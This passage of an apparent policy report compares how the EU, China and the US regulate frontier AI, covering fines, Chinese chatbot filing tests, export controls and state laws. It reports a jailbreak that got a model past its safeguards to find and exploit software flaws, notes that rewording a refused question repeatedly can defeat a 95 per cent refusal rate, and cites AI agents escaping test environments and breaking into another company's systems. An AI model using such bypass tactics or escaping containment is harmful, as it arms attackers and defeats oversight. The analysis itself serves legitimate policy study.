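5. **Investigation.** The Commission sends a formal request for the missing results, with a deadline. Northlight's reply is incomplete, which is itself a ground for a fine. Independent experts then evaluate the model for the AI Office and find that the safeguards are easy to bypass.
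6. **Correction.** The Commission asks Northlight to fix the safeguards or restrict the model. Northlight could offer binding commitments at this point, but it refuses.
7. **Penalty.** Under *Article 101*, the Commission must show that the breach was intentional or negligent, send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. If Northlight's turnover is €20 billion, the fine can be at most €600 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or even increase it.

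If a breach has a one-in-four chance of ending in the maximum fine, the expected penalty is €150 million. A company that stood to gain more than that from an early release would still expect to profit from the breach. Losing access to the EU market is a much bigger threat. If a quarter of Northlight's sales are in the EU, six months without them would cost it €2.5 billion in revenue. But European businesses would lose the model too, so the Commission might hesitate to carry out the threat.

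### Do the rules spread abroad?

Supporters of EU regulation often point to the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become global because companies would rather make one product for everyone than a separate version for Europe. Some large American companies have changed their practices. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data and adding signals that show where content came from. Anthropic plans a tool for detecting watermarks in its models' text, Google and Meta have promised transparency and watermarking tools, and Microsoft has changed its internal governance and risk management.

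How much such changes affect people outside Europe depends on the duty. Once a company posts a training-data summary online, people everywhere can read it, but a watermark protects people outside Europe only if the company uses it there too. Some providers have also not followed the largest companies. In late August, more than 30 still owed the Commission a detailed summary.

Persuading governments has been harder. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels has so far failed to win Trump over to a global AI pact, and hopes that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will improve its chances. Some American states have set their own compute thresholds, though they may not have taken the idea from Europe.

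### Burdens and early concepts

Critics say that the Act burdens companies, and the EU partly agrees. But it attributed much of the unexpected burden to missing standards and authorities, so at least some of that burden may disappear once these are in place. It also accepted that the old duty on staff training burdened smaller firms most. Not all small companies want lighter enforcement, though. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms in Europe, complained to Soares that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face intrusion. The Omnibus gives no overall figure for what compliance has cost, so it is hard to say whether the delay was worth the lost protection.

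The complaint that the law locks in early ideas has better support. The original list of bans left out AI-made sexual images, and legislators had to narrow the definition of a safety component because it risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The research exclusion made sense when a model in a laboratory could do little harm to anyone outside, but it makes less sense for agents that can break into other companies' computers during a test.

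The compute threshold could become outdated in the same way. If better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 5 × 10^25 operations would need only 5 × 10^24, and the presumption would no longer cover it. The Commission can respond by changing the threshold or designating the model individually, but it has no similar power over the research exclusion. However, the Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the Act within two years, at least when companies want more time to comply.

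### Which outcomes the law serves

The Act most directly serves the aim of avoiding catastrophe. Its duties on systemic-risk models cover the risks of large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with biological or nuclear weapons. The expert panel and the AI Office's own evaluations also make decisions about powerful models better informed, though each company still decides for itself whether to train one.

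The Act does less to keep many futures open. MacAskill would want new institutions to expire unless renewed. The Act has no such expiry date, though ordinary legislators can change it. Its bans on manipulation and social scoring restrict some tools a would-be autocrat might use. But it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a government from building an AI army that obeys one person.

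## China's registration, labelling and export rules

China has no general AI law like the EU's. Since 2022 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has issued a series of narrow rules, often jointly with other ministries, that each cover one type of service. The state also reviews public chatbots before their release, whereas the EU mostly relies on developers to assess their own models at that stage. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* describes the strategy as writing targeted rules for concrete problems first, then passing a comprehensive national law once conditions allow.

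### One rule at a time

| In force from | What the rule covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and online shops | File the algorithm with the regulator; let users switch off personal recommendations |
| January 2023 | Synthetic content, such as face swaps and cloned voices | Label it; tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit |
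| August 2023 | Generative AI services open to the public | Assess and file the service; use lawful training data; keep out prohibited content |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Add a visible label and a hidden one |
| July 2026 | AI that imitates human companionship | Protect users from dependence and emotional harm |

Companies had to file a recommendation algorithm within ten working days after launching it. For generative AI, the regulator moved this check to before launch. The 2023 measures also require providers to respect "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

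The labelling rules divide the work between the companies that generate content and the platforms that spread it. A company that generates a video must put a visible notice on the picture and a record in the metadata, which is descriptive data stored with the file. When someone uploads the video, the platform reads the metadata and tells viewers that the video is AI-made. If the metadata is missing but the uploader says they used AI, the platform marks the video as possibly AI-made. If the uploader says nothing but the platform's software finds traces of AI, the platform marks it as suspected AI-made. A screenshot does not keep the metadata, so the system often depends on honest uploaders and good detection software.

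Regulators can make narrow rules quickly. The CAC published its draft on human-like AI in December 2025, and the final measures took effect about seven months later, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) reports that the draft required providers to step in when a user showed extreme distress, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship. The draft also required a security assessment when a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The disadvantage is that narrow rules accumulate, so a companion app now has to comply with separate rules on human-like AI, generative AI and labels.

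### Filing a public chatbot

The 2023 measures do not specify how safe a chatbot has to be. The numbers come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee. A national standard replaced it in November 2025 and kept the same approach. Under the 2024 document, a company with a new chatbot would go through these steps:

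1. It works out which procedure applies. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs national filing, and in practice this includes most chatbots open to the public. An app that only calls a model somebody else has already filed needs the simpler registration with a local office. Research models and internal tools that the public cannot use need neither.
2. It checks its training data. If more than 5 per cent of a sample from any source is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source. Staff then read at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the collection, with a pass mark of 98 per cent.
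3. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
4. It tests refusals with two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of 300 that it should answer, which include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without this second test, a company could pass by making its model refuse everything political.
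5. It sends its report, question banks and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there review the file and try the model themselves, then pass the case to the national office, which issues a filing number.
6. After release, the company must display the model's name and filing number where users can see them.

The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, so only the officials' own tests are run by people the company did not choose or employ. But those tests happen before the public gets access, and a company that fails them cannot sell the product in the meantime.

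By 31 October 2026 the national office had accepted 1,245 services, and local offices had registered 955 applications built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. One company can file several services, so these are not counts of companies or of separate models. The notice gives no rejection figures or test scores, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the check is. The growth does show that filing has not closed the market to new products.

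### Campaigns and penalties

The CAC enforces its rules partly through campaigns, in which local offices and platforms focus on a list of problems for a few months. It launched one on AI in April 2026. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists the targets of the campaign's first phase, including models released without the required filing, unsafe training data, missing labels, and tools or lessons for removing labels. The second phase dealt with content, including fake news, impersonation, and apps that undress people in photographs.

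Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that in the first phase of the campaign, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, and took down nine open-source datasets. The total has no breakdown by penalty, so it may include many products that only had to fix a fault. Huawei added a check for filing and labels to its app store, so an unfiled app can lose its customers before an official looks at it.

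The second phase removed about 5.6 million items and penalised 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published cases include accounts that faked disaster scenes on the video app Kuaishou and other platforms, and accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with lurid plots. Several services hosted AI characters that produced sexual content. Those that refused to correct this faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The CAC masked the names of the accounts and services and did not state the amounts of the fines.

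For large companies, fines are probably a much weaker threat than losing access to China's market. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, far below the EU's limits. The CAC can cut off market access without the long procedure that the European Commission has to follow. But removing an app doesn't stop people from running their own copies of a model once its developer has published the weights, as most leading Chinese developers do.

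### Towards a general law

Several parts of the government have promised broader legislation. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a vice-minister of justice listed comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said the commission was speeding up this work and would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, from development to use.

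Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that the plans extend to data and computing power, and that Wang said developers must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods, as well as sandboxes in which to test products under relaxed rules. The agency also wants to review the rules regularly and change those that no longer fit. Standards for the development stage would fill a large gap, since the present filing system applies only once a company wants to offer a service to the public. Wang gave no date for the law.

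### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted and banned exports. The proposal would ban the export of technology for writing and mutating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the bans would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for national defence.

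For other large models, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any one of which would make a licence necessary:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions another condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data". The CAC defines this term broadly as data whose leak could endanger security, the economy or social stability.

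No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, while four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters. The two measures differ so much because many Chinese developers use designs that activate only a small part of a model at a time. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, a word or part of a word in the training text. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion at once, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. The total is

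6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

or about an eighth of the compute threshold. A parameter count catches this model, but a developer could avoid the control by building one with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is harder to evade and also harder to apply, because the draft does not name a ranking and different rankings disagree.

The exemptions are wide. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints answers in which the commerce ministry says the controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, or access to a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that ran it on its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. New open-source releases and some joint research would also get automatic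 licences. The ministry says that most AI technology would remain free to export.

Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of all the listed technologies. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to a state broadcaster's account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration therefore seems quick, at least for companies the government wants to succeed.

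The ministry's stated aims are to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The ban on AI-written malicious code fits these aims, but other parts of the rules look more like protection of commercial secrets. ChinaTalk points out that registration applies when a foreign buyer takes control of a technology's owner. Meta tried to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, they could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence, which would keep the technology in Chinese hands but not make it safer.

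### Does the system address frontier risks?

There is strong evidence that China's rules are mainly for controlling information. A service needs filing only if it can influence public opinion, so a dangerous model with no public users doesn't need to be filed. The question bank starts with political offences, and none of its five groups tests whether a model can escape from its operators or copy itself. The CAC mainly supervises the internet, and most of the cases it published in 2026 concerned content. Some of this protects people in ways that many democracies would support, and the EU has banned undressing apps too. But the same offices and question banks keep political criticism out of chatbots.

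The pass marks are better suited to censorship than to preventing catastrophe, because a censor can tolerate an occasional forbidden joke, while a single correct answer about making a nerve agent could be disastrous. A model can answer one in 20 of the questions it should refuse and still pass. If each new wording of a forbidden question had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 14 wordings would have slightly better than even odds of getting an answer.

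Chinese officials have nonetheless taken loss of control over AI seriously for some time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the idea to a safety framework that appeared under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. According to the framework, nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources, replicating itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and a newer one includes a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). These frameworks are guidance and do not bind developers the way the filing rules do.

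Policy on AI agents is closer to a binding rule. In May 2026, three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sealed-off test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

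The same agent policy aims for 70 per cent of major industries to adopt such systems by 2027. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk ones regulate themselves. Sorting by sector has a weakness, because an agent doing office work in a low-risk sector may be just as able to break out of its environment as one in a hospital.

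青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own and even threaten human survival. The article appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called the article's language the strongest on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

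The essay's proposals are milder than its warning. It calls for better monitoring, early warning, emergency response and shared safety tools, with international cooperation starting on less sensitive subjects such as climate forecasts and disaster relief. It does not propose slowing development. It also criticises unnamed countries for their export controls and exclusive clubs. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), an earlier commentary on the journal's website, used loss of control in a similar way. It treated the July break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI agents as proof that America's market-led policy neglects safety. A government can use a risk to criticise a rival and still believe the risk is real, but such articles are weaker evidence of its intentions than a standard that costs its own companies money.

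The present system is therefore mostly a tool for controlling information and protecting users. Adapting it to frontier risks would be easier than building a new one, since China already has a check before release, offices to run it and the power to withdraw products. The CAC could add tests for hacking or escape to the filing procedure, but it would need engineers who can run them. It would also have to start earlier, because a model could escape during training or internal testing, before its developer has filed anything. The EU's research exclusion leaves the same gap.

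The system is least suited to keeping many possible futures open. More than 700 million people in China use generative AI, and the public chatbots they use must support the Communist Party's list of values. MacAskill warned that a society could make its moral opinions permanent by training them into every new mind. China's rules are provisional and officials revise them often, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss alternatives to the Party's values makes it harder for users to question those values.

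## The United States: an emergency export order, state laws and a voluntary accord

The United States has no federal law that sets safety rules for frontier AI. To restrict two AI models in June 2026, the government used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Some states and companies have written their own safety rules, but the federal officials who shut the models down were not enforcing any of them.

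Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against being used this way. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and foreigners inside the United States, except permanent residents. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for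 everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the Commerce Department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation requires a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

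### The security case

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, publicly gave the government's side. In his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

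There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on such a report. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If Fable's safeguards had a serious flaw, the public could use those abilities. Officials could not know on a Friday afternoon how serious the flaw was, and they could reverse a mistaken shutdown more easily than a successful attack on a power grid.

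The published evidence suggests that the hole was small. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. These were the company's own tests, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also examined Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, the order hardly hindered attackers, who could have used another model.

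Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, also quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers. That makes a vendetta against Anthropic a less convincing explanation, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

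The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter blocked harmless coding requests more often too.

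### Is using a model an export?

Sending someone a copy of a model's weights looks much like exporting technology, but Fable's users never receive the weights. They type a prompt, and a computer under Anthropic's control sends back an answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this matters. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule applies only if the technology is actually released, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not enough. Commerce might reply that rivals can distil a model by training their own on thousands of its answers. But the rule expressly excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

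Mayer Brown adds that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. The order was also far broader than one of its legal grounds, a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, because it also cut off civilians in countries such as Canada.

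Rozenshtein, a law professor, still thought the legal basis plausible. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular answers. An American legal technology firm with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided the question.

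### Enforcement without a published standard

No federal document specified how hard a model must be to jailbreak, or how much harm a jailbreak must make possible before the government would step in, so Anthropic had no published rule to comply with. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic objected that if any narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, since perfect resistance does not seem to be possible.

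The end of the dispute did not produce a standard either. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented the firm that sued, points out that Lutnick's letter gives no criteria for reinstating it and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The commitments also bind only Anthropic.

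S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce office that handles export controls, defended this approach to Congress in July. He said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and needed no review by other departments. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal". That threat will probably get companies to cooperate, but a company that doesn't know what will trigger a penalty may hold back safe models or concentrate on pleasing officials, neither of which makes an unsafe model safer.

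The threat also affects a formally voluntary scheme that Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June. The order invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. But after 12 June, a developer had good reason to fear what might happen if it refused.

In August, officials and leading companies met at the White House to discuss a framework for these reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the framework secret, which annoyed smaller developers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. A secret standard may be enough for the companies that have seen it, but it doesn't help their competitors, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials apply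 it fairly.

Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed list of dangerous tests could help attackers. A public standard could leave those details out. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack;
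- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same things. If officials had agreed in advance to act only above a certain score, Anthropic could have disputed the score instead of the basis of the order. The drawback is that the companies writing this scale would also be judged by it.

### California and New York

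State laws set public rules for frontier developers, but they don't give state officials the power to take a dangerous model off the market.

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act originally differed from SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows SB 53 but adds provisions on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight.

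| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| **Companies with the fullest duties** | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
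| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Main authority** | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services, which can also write further rules |

Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. California protects employees who report dangers, and requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

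SB 53's strongest provision lets the state penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He worries that companies will submit one document for the law and follow another in practice.

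The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. If skipping a required report allowed an early release that brought in an extra $20 million, a company that cared only about money would skip it and pay the fine, even if it was certain to get caught. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter it more than the fine.

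### Models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world but use too little training compute to count as a "frontier model" under either state law. Its developer would then not owe the public report that the laws require for a frontier release.

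SB 53 could still apply to Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one model above the threshold, and Kaplan said "most", not "all". A covered company must have a safety framework, but the framework has to deal only with models above the threshold. The company could follow its framework perfectly and still release a very capable model that the framework didn't cover.

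California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a figure for the original run alone would not settle whether the law applies. A model that starts at 8 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold if the developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve it.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe but falls outside both state laws. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (MultiState, 2026) shows that New York legislators started from the same 10^26 figure and a minimum training cost of $100 million.

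California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The department could identify the problem in these reviews, but it can only recommend a change, which legislators would have to pass. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would be the quickest fix. A threshold based on capability would match the danger better, but a developer would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied.

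### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the ban would leave the country with no state rules and no national policy to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from Trump's tax bill.

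Trump then tried to reach the same end without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). He wanted to avoid 50 conflicting state laws. But an executive order cannot overturn a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

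The fear of conflicting state laws is reasonable, since a developer cannot easily make a different model for each state. There is less reason for it with frontier safety laws than with laws on other uses of AI, because New York rewrote its law to match California's, so a company can use much the same framework and report in both states.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is a more serious attempt to override state AI laws, and it offers federal rules in exchange. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan negotiated the frontier safety bill for months. Whether it would improve on the state laws depends on what the federal rules require and whether an agency can enforce them.

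Senators from both parties have also been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Democrats won the midterm elections in November and plan their own AI bills for January 2027. Meanwhile, SB 53 remains in force and New York's law is about to take effect.

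### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control. First, it will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models. Second, an internal team will check that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor will also check the monitoring. Fourth, an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

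This is how large companies already handle financial risk. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sees an advantage in using the same method for AI, because developers know more than regulators and detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. But financial auditors work from agreed accounting standards. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the White House document sets no common testing method, names no common auditor, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

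The signatories agreed on some dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. CNA (2026) reports the White House's summary:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

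The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The dates are still useful, because outsiders can easily see whether a company has named an auditor. They will find it much harder to see whether the auditor had enough access or whether the board acted on the findings, since the published commitments do not require the companies to release the reports.

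Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties for a breach and no agency to supervise it. A company that lied to customers about its audits might face a consumer-protection case, but one that openly missed a deadline would probably suffer only embarrassment. The Commerce Department could send another export letter if it thought a model dangerous, but that power is separate from the accord and doesn't depend on whether the company passed its audits.

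The accord allows for stronger rules later, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Amodei's proposal for binding law

Amodei published an outline for federal legislation on 30 November 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had supported the state transparency laws, but Amodei had argued since June that transparency was no longer enough. His plan would combine the four functions in one law.

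**Setting rules.** Congress would require developers to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before making their models more powerful. These rules would be a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier, more detailed Anthropic framework from June, which suggests who might be covered. That framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. On Kaplan's figures, that compute threshold would suit current models much better than California's.

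**Measurement.** Independent testers would examine models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Thezvi supports audits of the companies' risk reports, but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. Without good audits, a careless company could fill in every heading of its report and reveal very little.

**Implementation.** The most unusual part is a rule that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to work on its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. A 60-day wait would allow at most six new generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models, which would allow up to 26. The real numbers would be lower because training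 also takes time. People and older models could continue the research during the wait, so the rule would slow progress without stopping it.

Anthropic's own rule exempts safety work, and a law with the same exemption would need inspectors who can tell safety work from other research. A new model that writes better tests for its successor is doing safety work, but the company may also learn from those tests how to make the successor more capable.

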